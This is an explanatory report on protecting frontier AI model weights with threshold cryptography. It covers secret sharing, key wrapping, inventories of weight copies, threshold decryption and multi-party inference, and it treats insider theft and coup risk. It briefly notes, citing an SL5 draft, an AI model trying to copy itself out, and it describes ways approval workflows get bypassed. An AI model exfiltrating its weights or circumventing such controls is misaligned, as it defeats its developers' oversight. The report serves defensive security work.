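# Threshold Custody of Frontier AI Model Weights: What Is Practical at Scale

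## What threshold custody of model weights is

Threshold custody of model weights is a way of guarding an AI model so that no one person can decrypt it. The lab that built the model encrypts it and divides control of the key among n *keyholders*. The model can be decrypted only when m of them, called the *quorum*, act together. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, the lab can still decrypt its model if two keyholders lose their shares, and two dishonest keyholders cannot decrypt it on their own. The mathematics dates from 1979, and cryptographers understand it well. Applying it to a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, is harder because such a lab copies its models constantly and needs many of them decrypted all the time.

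### What a copy of the weights is worth

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers. The numbers start out more or less random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months on thousands of chips until the model's output is useful. The finished numbers are called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model.

A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American policy research organization, centers on how much less it costs to use a stolen frontier model than to train one. Training one takes chips, data and accumulated know-how. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief needs only the model's architecture (how the weights fit together), which might be worked out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing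 power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

So a copy of the weights is nearly the whole asset. It doesn't include the lab's researchers or its next model, and running it for many users at once still takes a lot of chips. But it works without the filters and usage logs that the lab puts around its own service, and the lab cannot take it back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly.

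### Why people with access are the hard case

Most security measures, including passwords, hardware login keys, encrypted disks and guards at the data centre door, separate people who have permission from people who don't. They work well against outsiders but do little to stop someone who has permission from misusing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that building a large language model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. The first defence it proposes is "least privilege", under which people get access only if they need it and only for as long as they need it. This reduces the number of people with access but doesn't restrain those who still have it.

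Some of the promises in labs' safety frameworks, which set out precautions for more dangerous models, have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use strong access controls and authentication "to limit unauthorized access". That wording doesn't cover an engineer who has permission or the executive who grants it, since both are authorized.

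*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a state, and argues that the most significant threat to a lab's security comes from its own senior people. A chief executive could demand an unmonitored version of the model without guardrails and justify it on respectable grounds, such as productivity or legal liability. Employees would find this hard to refuse. Once AI systems do most of the research, few employees may need access to the best models, which would leave few people in a position to notice. Security therefore has to hold against "even the most senior insiders", and one measure the paper suggests is to require permission from several parties before anyone can access a model without guardrails.

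This argument rests on incentives and imagined scenarios, with no recorded case behind it, and the three authors said in 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than what then existed. They also admit that a leader powerful enough to worry about may be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. They reply that many would-be usurpers would take an opportunity but not go to great lengths to create one, and that it is harder to find an excuse for scrapping a safeguard that imposes little burden. If they are right, threshold custody must also require a quorum to replace the keyholders or switch off the scheme.

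Even then, the scheme addresses only part of Forethought's concern. A quorum can stop an executive from stealing the weights or starting a private copy, but not from misusing an approved copy or having a hidden loyalty trained into the model beforehand.

There are reasons to restrain insiders besides the risk of a coup. The 32 specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting a planted candidate hired. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, adds a newer kind of insider, an AI model that tries to copy itself out.

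### Splitting a secret

The tool underneath threshold custody is secret sharing. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a piece of data into n pieces so that any k of them restore it, while k − 1 of them reveal "absolutely no information" about it. (Shamir's k is the m used here.)

A 2-of-3 split can be made with a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and the keyholders are A, B and C. The arithmetic works like a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so counting on from 10 returns to 0. The lab picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line 7 + 5x. The line's height at x = 0 is the secret. A receives the height at x = 1, which is 12, or 1 on the clock. B receives the height at x = 2, which is 17, or 6. C receives the height at x = 3, which is 22, or 0. The lab then destroys its record of the line.

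Two points determine a line, so any two keyholders can recover the secret. Suppose A and C combine their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the height goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, which is 10 on the eleven-hour clock. That change is spread over two steps, so the slope is half of 10, or 5. Moving back from x = 1 to x = 0 subtracts 5 from A's 1, which gives −4, or 7 on the clock, so the secret is 7.

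A cannot recover the secret alone, because A knows only that the line has height 1 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 1; if it were 1, the slope would be 0; if it were 2, the slope would be 10, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Because the lab chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, as they were before A received the share. A faster computer would not help, because A's share alone contains no information about the secret.

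Higher thresholds use a curve instead of a line. Three points fix a parabola, and in general m points fix one polynomial of degree m − 1. A real 256-bit key is a number of up to 78 digits, so the clock must be correspondingly large, but the reasoning is the same.

When a keyholder leaves, a lab can replace all the shares without changing the secret. It picks a new random line that passes through 0 at x = 0, say 3x, and adds its heights to the old shares. A's 1 becomes 4, B's 6 becomes 1 and C's 0 becomes 9. Any two of the new shares still give 7, but A's old share combined with B's new one gives the wrong answer, 1. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for custody systems in which a quorum approves operations and no party ever learns the full secret, treats refreshing shares this way as routine maintenance. However, two departed keyholders who both kept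 their old shares can still rebuild the 7, so after enough departures the lab also needs a new secret.

The choice of m and n determines how many keyholders it takes to approve an action and how many it takes to block one. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* gives the example of a company that signs its cheques with a threshold scheme, so that a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a signature. Any n − m + 1 keyholders can block an action by not taking part. That is three people in a 3-of-5 scheme but only two in a 4-of-5 scheme, which could happen by accident if both are on holiday.

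### Wrapping: splitting a small key instead of a huge file

Each share in Shamir's scheme is as big as the secret. Splitting a two-terabyte weight file among five people would produce ten terabytes of shares and require a slow calculation every time the file is opened. Labs can avoid this by encrypting one key with another, a technique called wrapping.

1. The lab generates a random *data key*, 32 bytes long, and encrypts one file of weights with it.
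2. It encrypts the data key with another key, the *wrapping key*, and stores the encrypted data key beside the file.
3. It splits the wrapping key among the keyholders and destroys the whole original.

To open the file, a quorum uses the wrapping key to recover the data key, which decrypts the weights. One wrapping key can serve thousands of files, each with its own data key. When a keyholder leaves, the lab has to update some shares of the wrapping key and perhaps re-encrypt some 32-byte data keys, but it doesn't have to re-encrypt the terabytes of weights.

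Engineers already wrap the keys to model weights, but without splitting the wrapping key. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on small devices, the developer encrypts each model under its own random key and then encrypts that key so that only one particular chip can unwrap it. *CryptoTensors* (2025), an encrypted file format for distributing language models, is meant to make a file useless to anyone without the keys, but it assumes that the service handing out the keys is trustworthy and leaves protecting that service out of scope. That is reasonable for a file format, but it doesn't restrain the insiders who run the key service. Splitting the wrapping key replaces trust in that service with trust that no m keyholders will collude.

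Threshold custody protects the weights only until they are decrypted. After that, anyone who can read them in a computer's memory, or who has kept the data key, no longer needs a quorum. Data centres can partly address this with enclaves (isolated environments that run only approved code) and attestation (signed proof from the hardware of what is running).

### A threshold is not a two-person rule

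Many organizations have a similar-sounding rule called *two-party authorization*, under which software will not carry out an action until a second person approves it. Anthropic has announced a control of this kind for its own weights. If an engineer asks to copy some weights, the key service releases the key once a colleague approves. But the service holds the entire key throughout, and only a setting prevents it from releasing the key without approval.

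An approval workflow depends on settings that an administrator can change. Someone with enough control over the key service may be able to cut the number of required approvals from two to one, or create a second account and approve their own request. RAND calls it "critical" that nobody can bypass multiparty authorization of security-relevant code, and lists the usual ways of doing so, such as using a "force submit" feature or reaching the files directly instead of through the standard tools. Thiergart and colleagues require dual authorization for critical operations on protected models, and accept either split cryptographic knowledge or an approval workflow as enforcement. The two are probably about equal against a thief who has stolen one employee's login. Split knowledge is stronger against the administrator, or an executive who can dismiss the administrator, because no change of settings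 lets them determine the key with fewer shares than the threshold.

A cryptographic threshold can fail in several ways. Somebody may have kept a backup of the unsplit wrapping key, all five keyholders may report to the same boss, or the system that saves the next model may be configured to write it unencrypted. RAND's most demanding tier addresses the backup problem with an "irrecoverable key policy", which forbids any alternative route to the key. Under this policy, a lab that loses too many shares also loses whatever those shares protected.

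### RAND's security levels

That tier belongs to a scale that much of the field now uses. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker a system can probably withstand, and each level includes the measures of the ones below. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Insiders are outside the threat model at SL2, although RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 would let at most 20 people copy the weights and require several people to approve each full copy, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The scale therefore involves executives mainly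 as approvers. At SL4, RAND does consider a senior official who has gone bad, but its remedy is to tell staff clearly whom to report to, possibly the FBI. A lab could therefore reach quite a high level and still have a chief executive who can take the weights.

As of December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have announced that it holds its weights under threshold custody, and the research literature describes no such deployment. An announcement may have been reported only in the news, and a lab could also be using a scheme without disclosing it, since companies have good reason to keep details of their defences private. The closest things made public are plans. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do next. It ranks eighth in importance a tamper-proof "secure weight module", special hardware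 for safeguarding weights that has yet to be designed and built.

### What "feasible" means

Whether threshold custody is feasible depends on which copies of the weights it covers, how long it makes people and machines wait, and how often the lab bypasses it.

Coverage matters because a thief needs only one copy, so a vault achieves little if another copy sits in a researcher's folder. RAND notes that a less secure copy leaves the weights open to theft however thorough a system's security is elsewhere, and its SL2 benchmark allows for several untracked copies inside a lab's own network.

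A researcher who waits an hour for approval can usually do something else, but a cluster of ten thousand chips that idles for six minutes loses a thousand chip-hours. At the higher security levels, RAND's experts argued most over measures that would significantly reduce productivity, and some doubted that sharply cutting the number of people with access was necessary or even possible.

Bypass is the hardest problem to see from outside. It includes emergency access, standing exemptions, and keyholders who approve requests without reading them. Delays encourage it because staff with deadlines will look for another way in, and Forethought expects leaders to find costly safeguards the easiest to remove. Covering more copies of the weights means more requests and more waiting, so a lab that insists on covering every copy may end up with a quorum that everyone avoids.

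## Counting the copies a lab holds

A lab must count its copies of the weights before it can measure coverage. Ordinary work creates new copies all day without anyone deciding to make them, as training software saves the weights, serving software loads them, and storage systems duplicate them. No frontier lab appears to have published a full count, so the counts below are for an invented company, the *example lab*.

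### The example lab

The example lab has a model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In the form the lab runs for customers, each parameter takes 1 byte, so one copy takes 2 terabytes (TB).

Training took 90 days. Large runs break down often, so the software saved a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the model during training, every 30 minutes. That makes 48 a day and 4,320 in all. Each is a *full training state*, which includes the extra data needed to resume training, and takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 24 TB. All 4,320 would fill about 104 petabytes (PB; 1 PB is 1,000 TB). Keeping one a day would reduce that to 2.2 PB.

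The next phase was 30 days of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights according to how well it does. This phase produced a snapshot every 5 minutes, for a total of 8,640.

The lab's staff have also made 2,000 *variants* of the base model. Of these, 1,900 are *adapters*, files of changes that are 20 GB each and work only with the base model. The other 100 are *merged models*, complete copies of 2 TB each with the changes built in.

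The lab offers customers three models, each assumed to be 2 TB for simplicity. It runs each model on 200 *serving groups* at each of 10 sites. A serving group is a set of chips that together hold one running copy, so there are 3 × 10 × 200 = 6,000 *live copies*.

The table below adds the other kinds of copy a lab has to list. The sizes come from the example lab, and the lifetimes are guesses, since labs seldom publish theirs.

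| Kind of copy | What creates it | Size | How long it lasts | Full capability on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training state | Training software | 24 TB | Hours, or years if kept | Yes, if saved late in the run |
| Reinforcement-learning snapshot | Training software | 2 TB, or about 40 GB if it holds only changes | Minutes, unless kept | Yes if complete; changes alone, no |
| Release candidate | Staff who pick a snapshot to test | 2 TB | Weeks or months | Yes |
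| Compressed version | Engineers, using conversion software | 1 to 2 TB | As long as the product | Nearly |
| Merged variant | Researchers and product teams | 2 TB | Days to years | Yes |
| Adapter | Researchers and product teams | 20 GB | Days to years | No |
| Distilled model | A training job that imitates a larger model | A fraction of 2 TB | As long as the product | Only part of it |
| Live copy | Serving software | 2 TB | Until a restart or an update | Yes |
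| Cache | Training or serving software | Up to 2 TB | Until something overwrites it | Yes, if complete |
| Backup | Storage systems | Same as the original | Often longer than the original | Same as the original |

The checkpoints, snapshots, merged models and live copies come to 19,060 complete models. They don't all exist at once, because software can delete most snapshots within minutes. Checkpoints from the first days of training are also much weaker than those from the last. But the total leaves out all caches and backups.

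### How real models compare

Two trillion parameters is a realistic size. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, with 1 trillion parameters, in July 2025. A year later it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion according to the lab's *Kimi K3* model card. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another Chinese lab, has 1.6 trillion, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* catalogue page. The French company Mistral published a 1-trillion-parameter model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). These are all open models, and closed labs mostly keep their parameter counts private.

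File sizes vary more than parameter counts because labs store parameters at different precisions. The software developer Simon Willison noted the download sizes of Kimi K2 in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) and Kimi K3 in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for sending updated weights between clusters, gives the size of Nvidia's much smaller Nemotron-3 Super.

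| Model | Parameters | Size of one copy | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120 billion | 247 GB | 2.06 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 959 GB | 0.96 |
| Example lab (invented) | 2 trillion | 2 TB | 1.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 0.56 |

The 90-day run is fairly long for an open model. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. A 60-day run that saved every 30 minutes would still produce 2,880 checkpoints.

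### Copies made during training

A full training state is twelve times the size of a served copy because training stores each parameter more precisely, as a 4-byte number, and keeps extra data about it. The optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter, usually keeps two running averages per parameter at 4 bytes each, which brings the total to 12 bytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the same way and gets 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters.

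Other counts of bytes per parameter are possible. *TierCheck* (2026), a system for saving checkpoints, gives 14 because it includes the rounded 2-byte copy that the chips calculate with. At that rate, the example lab's checkpoints would fill 121 PB. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with a different optimizer, Muon, which normally keeps one running average instead of two. That would reduce the count to 8 bytes and each of the example lab's training states to 16 TB.

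A lab that may need to resume training has to keep the optimizer state, which *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls essential to a successful restart. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard it, leaving 8 TB of parameters. Rounding each parameter to 1 byte then gives the 2 TB served model. A training state's size is therefore less of an obstacle to theft than it looks, at least for a thief who can process the file before taking it out.

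A checkpoint is also rarely one file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which each process in the training job saves its own piece in parallel. On a cluster of ten thousand chips, the example lab's 24 TB state would be saved as ten thousand files of about 2.4 GB each. The list has to count each checkpoint's files as a single copy, or it will contain 43 million entries by the end of the run.

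Reinforcement learning makes copies in more places. The job typically uses one set of machines to adjust the weights and another, the rollout cluster, to run the model on practice tasks. Each holds its own copies, and the rollout cluster needs the new version after every adjustment. Jiang and colleagues put the time to send a full 1-trillion-parameter checkpoint between two Amazon cloud regions at 87.5 minutes, which is far too slow for a lab that updates every 5 minutes. But in six open models they found that only 0.6 to 1.2% of the stored values changed at each step, because most adjustments are so small that rounding removes them, so their system sends only the changes.

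They also cite a report that changes averaged just under 2% of a checkpoint of about a terabyte. At that ratio, an update at the example lab would be about 40 GB. Like an adapter, it would be useless to anyone without the version it modifies. Saving all 8,640 snapshots in full would take 17 PB.

Under the same design, the training machines keep the previous version of the weights in ordinary memory, spread across the whole job, to work out what has changed. A search of the disks would miss this copy. For a model of 550 billion parameters, Jiang and colleagues report about 36 GB on each of 32 processes, slightly more than one full copy in total. Rollout can also run on idle serving chips or in other data centres, so an unreleased model may be on machines that the lab normally uses for customers. The example lab's 6,000 live copies don't include any of these.

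Staff choose a few of the snapshots as release candidates and test them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies the weights after this last stage of training as an attacker's most likely immediate target. A single release can have more than one candidate. Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month after three more weeks of training, so at least two finished versions existed within a month.

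### Copies made from the finished model

Compression rounds the parameters to fewer digits so that the model fits on fewer chips. This usually lowers quality a little, but a lab can recover much of the loss by training the model in its compressed form. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, using 4-bit weights, so the compressed file is the full product. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, lists DeepSeek-V4 as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, with the base checkpoints in 8-bit.

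Compression doesn't need the original developer either. NVIDIA (2026) published its own 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in August. At a closed lab, any engineer who can read the weights could compress its model the same way. The example lab's model would shrink to about 1 TB, so a file half the expected size may still contain the whole model.

Merged variants are the easiest kind to underensure, because people think of them as by-products. For a single release, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for different domains and then consolidated them into one model, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page. Each specialist was presumably a complete model of about the same size, and a lab that deletes the specialists afterwards also has to delete every backup.

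The example lab's 1,900 adapters make up 95% of its variants but take up only 38 TB, while its 100 merged models take up 200 TB. Counting adapters and merged models together would overstate the number of stealable models twentyfold. Each adapter still needs a list entry that names its base, because an adapter and its base form a complete model.

Engineers make a distilled model by training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The new file contains none of the larger model's weights, and the engineers may never handle those weights, so a list that grows only when someone copies or edits a weight file will not include it. The training determines how much of the larger model's ability the distilled model picks up, and whether it belongs under threshold custody depends on what it can do.

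### Live copies, caches and backups

Of the copies in the table, the 6,000 live ones are the hardest to keep encrypted, because chips have to read the weights to use them. These live copies take up 12 PB of memory. The technology site i-SCOOP reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on systems of 64 or more AI chips. If each of the example lab's serving groups had 64 chips, the lab would be running 384,000 chips.

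A popular closed model is also spread widely, so ten sites may not be unusual. Anthropic has said that it trains and runs Claude on three families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs) and offers it on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Serving the model on these platforms involves three companies' buildings, staff and storage systems. There are probably also several sets of files for the same model, since software for different chips tends to arrange the weights differently.

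Engineers usually keep a cached copy of the weights at each site so that serving groups start faster. For the example lab, that adds at least 30 copies, one for each model at each site. If every serving group also keeps a copy on its own disks, that adds 6,000 more. A search for caches may also turn up the kind *DeepSeek-V4* describes, which stores on disk the model's partial work on prompts it has seen before. That cache holds no weights, so it doesn't belong on the list.

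People tend to overlook backups when counting copies. A storage system may back up any data an administrator has assigned to it and keep the backup for months after someone deletes the original. One backup of the example lab's daily checkpoints would double their storage from 2.2 PB to 4.4 PB.

### Registers of copies

A register is the written form of this inventory. The EU has made one a standard expectation for the most capable models through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may do so by other means instead. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules. According to the Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to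 the few companies that make the most advanced models.

Under that chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, companies that sign must record every stored copy of their unreleased weights in a secure internal registry of "all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". "Unreleased" most naturally means unpublished, which would include the weights of a model that customers can use but not download.

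The Code's registry requirement is a useful minimum, but threshold custody needs more. The requirement covers stored weights, and the Code deals with weights in use under a separate point about secure hardware, so a company could plausibly comply without listing any copies in use. The registry also lists places, so one storage system holding all 4,320 checkpoints might be a single entry.

That level of detail may be enough for controls at the boundary, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave a building. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) points out that such a limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights. But a lab that wants to require a quorum to open particular files has to know what each file is. An entry for one of the example lab's checkpoints might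 read: main model, day 60 of training, full training state, 24 TB, site 3, written by the training job, encrypted with data key 2,880, delete after seven days.

When a new snapshot appears every 5 minutes, nobody can write those entries by hand, so it is more practical for the key service to create them. Before the software saves a file, it requests a new data key, and the service issues one only after recording what the file is and where it will go. Every encrypted copy made this way therefore has an entry from the start. The register also needs protection, because it would show a thief what to steal and where to find it.

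### Finding copies that nobody listed

No register will list every copy. A researcher might save a model to a personal folder to debug it, or a script might write decrypted weights to a temporary disk and crash before deleting them.

The easiest check is to compare records that separate systems keep for their own purposes. If the training logs show 4,320 saves and the register shows 4,300, twenty copies need explaining. Storage bills and lists of chips in use can be checked against the register too. Running an unlisted copy takes a whole serving group of chips, which is hard to hide from whoever allocates them.

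Finding every copy by searching the disks is hard. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies only exact duplicates, and a single step of reinforcement learning or a change of format produces a completely different one. Searching for very large files fails when the software has split the model into thousands of pieces. A better test would compare a sample of numbers from a suspect file with the known model, after allowing for rounding and rearrangement. This should recognize closely related versions, since Jiang and colleagues found that about 99% of values stay the same from one step to the next. The test fails if an insider has encrypted the stolen copy with a private key, because the contents then look like random noise.

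To guard against that insider, the lab has to notice the copying itself. The Code calls for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices, and regular inspections of data centres for unauthorized people or equipment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a dedicated team that monitors how each person uses their access for anomalies. Such alerts are easier to interpret if few people have a reason to read whole weight files, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. There seems to be no public figure for how many stray copies a search at a frontier lab turns up, so it is hard to say how complete a good register would be.

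Thiergart and colleagues propose a stricter approach that would leave far less to search. They would confine all work that needs direct access to the weights (training, serving, fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings) to enclaves, each in a single building. They would also ban interactive coding there, so a researcher couldn't casually save a copy to a folder. Any transfer too big for an enclave's limited outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media. For the example lab, sending a new 2 TB model to its other nine sites could mean nine drives in transit, each needing its own line in the register until someone confirmed that it had been wiped.

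## Choosing what to split: the weights, the key or the computation

Once the lab has a list of its copies, it has to decide whether its keyholders will hold shares of the weights, of the key that protects them, or of a calculation that uses them. The table compares four designs for one 2 TB model at the example lab, with a 3-of-5 quorum.

| Design | What each keyholder holds | Who can see whole weights | Main cost |
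|---|---|---|---|
| Split the weight file | 2 TB of random-looking data | Whoever controls the machine that combines the shares | 10 TB to store, 6 TB to move at each opening |
| Split the wrapping key | 32 bytes | Whoever controls the opening machine, which also briefly holds the whole wrapping key | Keyholders' time |
| Threshold decryption | A few small sub-keys | Whoever controls the opening machine | Keyholders' computers must answer every request |
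| Compute on split weights | A share of the weights, on a server | Nobody while the model runs | Minutes or hours for each token |

### Splitting the weight file

The most direct design applies Shamir's method to the model weights. Software cuts the 2 TB file into 32-byte chunks and treats each one as a secret with its own random curve, for 62.5 billion curves in total. Each keyholder receives one point from every curve, or 2 TB of data. To open the model, three keyholders send their points, 6 TB in total, to one machine, which reconstructs every chunk. The transfer takes eight minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, compared with under three minutes for an ordinary encrypted copy.

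In return, the lab has no key that a thief could steal, and the secrecy of the shares doesn't depend on any cipher remaining unbroken. The second advantage matters little in practice, because nobody knows how to break a good cipher with a 256-bit key and a thief has easier ways to get the weights.

Storage needs are much larger during training. Every half hour, a 24 TB training state would become 120 TB of shares, and the shares of all 4,320 states would fill 518 PB. Replacing the shares after a keyholder leaves would require writing another 10 TB for every protected model.

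A person can keep a 32-byte share of a key on a smart card in a safe, but a 2 TB share of the weights has to sit in a storage system. If one team of administrators runs all five storage systems, that team can access enough shares to reconstruct the weights.

### Splitting the wrapping key

A wrapping key is 32 bytes long whether it protects a 2 TB model or a 24 TB training state, so five shares of it take 160 bytes. To open a file, three keyholders give their shares to a machine, which rebuilds the wrapping key and uses it. The machine should then erase the wrapping key and the file's data key.

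The key is vulnerable until then. Anyone who copies the whole wrapping key from the machine's memory can open every file the lab wrapped with it, without ever needing the quorum again. If the example lab used one wrapping key for its whole training run, opening a single checkpoint to restart a crashed job would put all 4,320 checkpoints at risk.

Using a separate wrapping key for each of the 90 days would limit the damage, because a stolen key would open at most 48 checkpoints. This would require 450 shares, 14.4 kilobytes in all. The lab could also rebuild the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the unwrapping itself and doesn't release the key. The lab would then have to trust the device and whoever can update its software.

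The key is also exposed when the lab adds files. An ordinary cipher encrypts and decrypts with the same key, so software that wraps a new data key every half hour needs the whole wrapping key each time. Public-key encryption avoids this by using one key to encrypt and another to decrypt. The training software keeps the encryption key, which need not be secret, and can save checkpoints without any keyholder. The lab splits only the decryption key.

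### Threshold decryption

Keyholders can also use their shares without ever combining them. *DiSE* (Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues, 2018) gave the first formal treatment of this for ordinary symmetric ciphers. Its fastest version needs no advanced mathematics. For a 3-of-5 quorum, it uses ten sub-keys, one for each possible group of three keyholders. Every member of a group holds that group's sub-key, so each keyholder has six. Any three keyholders have all ten between them, but any two have only nine, because they lack the one held by the other three.

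A machine that wants to wrap a data key does the following:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the data key, mixed with a random number so that the fingerprint gives nothing away, and sends it to three keyholders.
2. The keyholders' computers scramble the fingerprint with each of their sub-keys and return the results, which come to ten different numbers.
3. The machine combines the ten numbers into a mask, hides the data key under it, stores the hidden key with the fingerprint, and erases the mask.

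To open the file later, a machine sends the stored fingerprint to any three keyholders. If they approve, their computers repeat the scrambling and produce the same ten numbers, and the machine removes the mask. It then checks the data key against the fingerprint. If they don't match, something went wrong, such as a keyholder sending a false answer, but the machine can't tell which keyholder sent it.

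Nobody ever brings the ten sub-keys together, and the answers for one file are useless for another, so a thief who controls the opening machine gets only that file's data key. This is the main advantage over splitting the wrapping key, where the same thief could get everything wrapped under it.

In this scheme the machine needs a quorum to wrap a file as well as to open one, which is awkward for software that saves files all day. Threshold versions of public-key encryption remove the quorum for wrapping. The number of sub-keys also grows quickly, and a 10-of-20 quorum would need 167,960 of them. Other versions of the scheme give each keyholder a single small share, but their arithmetic is slower.

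Speed is not an obstacle. Agrawal and colleagues reported up to a million encryptions or decryptions per second. Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe a later scheme, built on heavier mathematics, that decrypts more than 6,000 records per second on a server and encrypts up to 3,000, adding about 500 bytes to each record. At 6,000 decryptions per second, the example lab could unwrap the data keys for all 19,060 of its complete models in about three seconds, far less time than people take to approve a request.

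Standards are a bigger gap. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published the final version of its call for threshold schemes in January 2026 to build a public body of reference material (NIST, 2026). NIST reports that the first phase brought in 26 preview write-ups from 23 teams, and it expected to issue the template for full submissions in October. It heard ten more preview talks in July and set an August deadline for a third phase. Because NIST is still collecting proposals, a lab that adopts threshold decryption now has no NIST standard to follow.

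### Computing on split weights

In the three designs so far, some machine ends up with the whole model. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by having several computers each hold shares of the weights and exchange messages to run the model together.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses three computers. To see the basic step, suppose the model has to multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 3, on the eleven-hour clock from the earlier example. The model's owner writes 7 as a sum of random numbers, 2 + 4 + 1. The user writes 3 as 5 + 6 + 3, which is 14, or 3 on the clock. Computer A receives the first and second numbers of each sum, B the second and third, and C the third and first. Each computer lacks one number from each sum, so it cannot tell what the weight or the input is.

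Multiplying the two sums out gives nine small products, and the computers do three each:

- A adds 2×5, 4×5 and 2×6 and gets 42, or 9 on the clock.
- B adds 4×6, 1×6 and 4×3 and also gets 42, or 9.
- C adds 1×3, 2×3 and 1×5 and gets 14, or 3.

The three results add up to 21, which equals 7×3 and is 10 on the clock. Each computer masks its result and sends it to a neighbour instead of adding the three together, so the product stays split for the next step.

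A model needs billions of these multiplications, but functions such as softmax are harder still. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, using exponentials and comparisons that take many rounds of messages. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) point out in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that this is the reverse of ordinary inference, where matrix multiplication takes most of the time.

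In 2023, Dong and colleagues needed about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, then the largest anyone had run by splitting the computation. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems published from 2022 to mid-2026. Under conventional protection, SIGMA ran the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, in 2024, and nobody had run a larger one since. Demonstrations with larger models made compromises, such as encrypting only part of a 70-billion-parameter model.

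The table gives their figures for time per token. The measured column covers models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the other two columns are projections.

| System | Setting | Measured | At 70 billion | At 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a trusted helper; excludes preparation | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| NEXUS | Computing on encrypted data, 32 queries at once | 52 seconds | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
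| PUMA | Three computers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so these systems are between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. Newer work has narrowed the gap only slightly. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made inference 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA, but closing a thousandfold gap would take about 17 successive speedups of 1.5 times. *FuseFSS* also treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise, so its speed doesn't show how fast a lab could run a model with hidden weights. *From Models to Services*, a review from November 2026, reports that most evaluations stop at the scale of BERT, a 2018 language model with roughly a hundred million parameters.

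If PUMA's time per token grows in proportion to model size, the example lab's 2-trillion-parameter model would need about 13 hours per token, and a 500-token answer would take nearly nine months. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which could cut the time substantially, although hiding which fraction is in use takes extra work. Even so, no plausible correction would make PUMA fast enough for a product.

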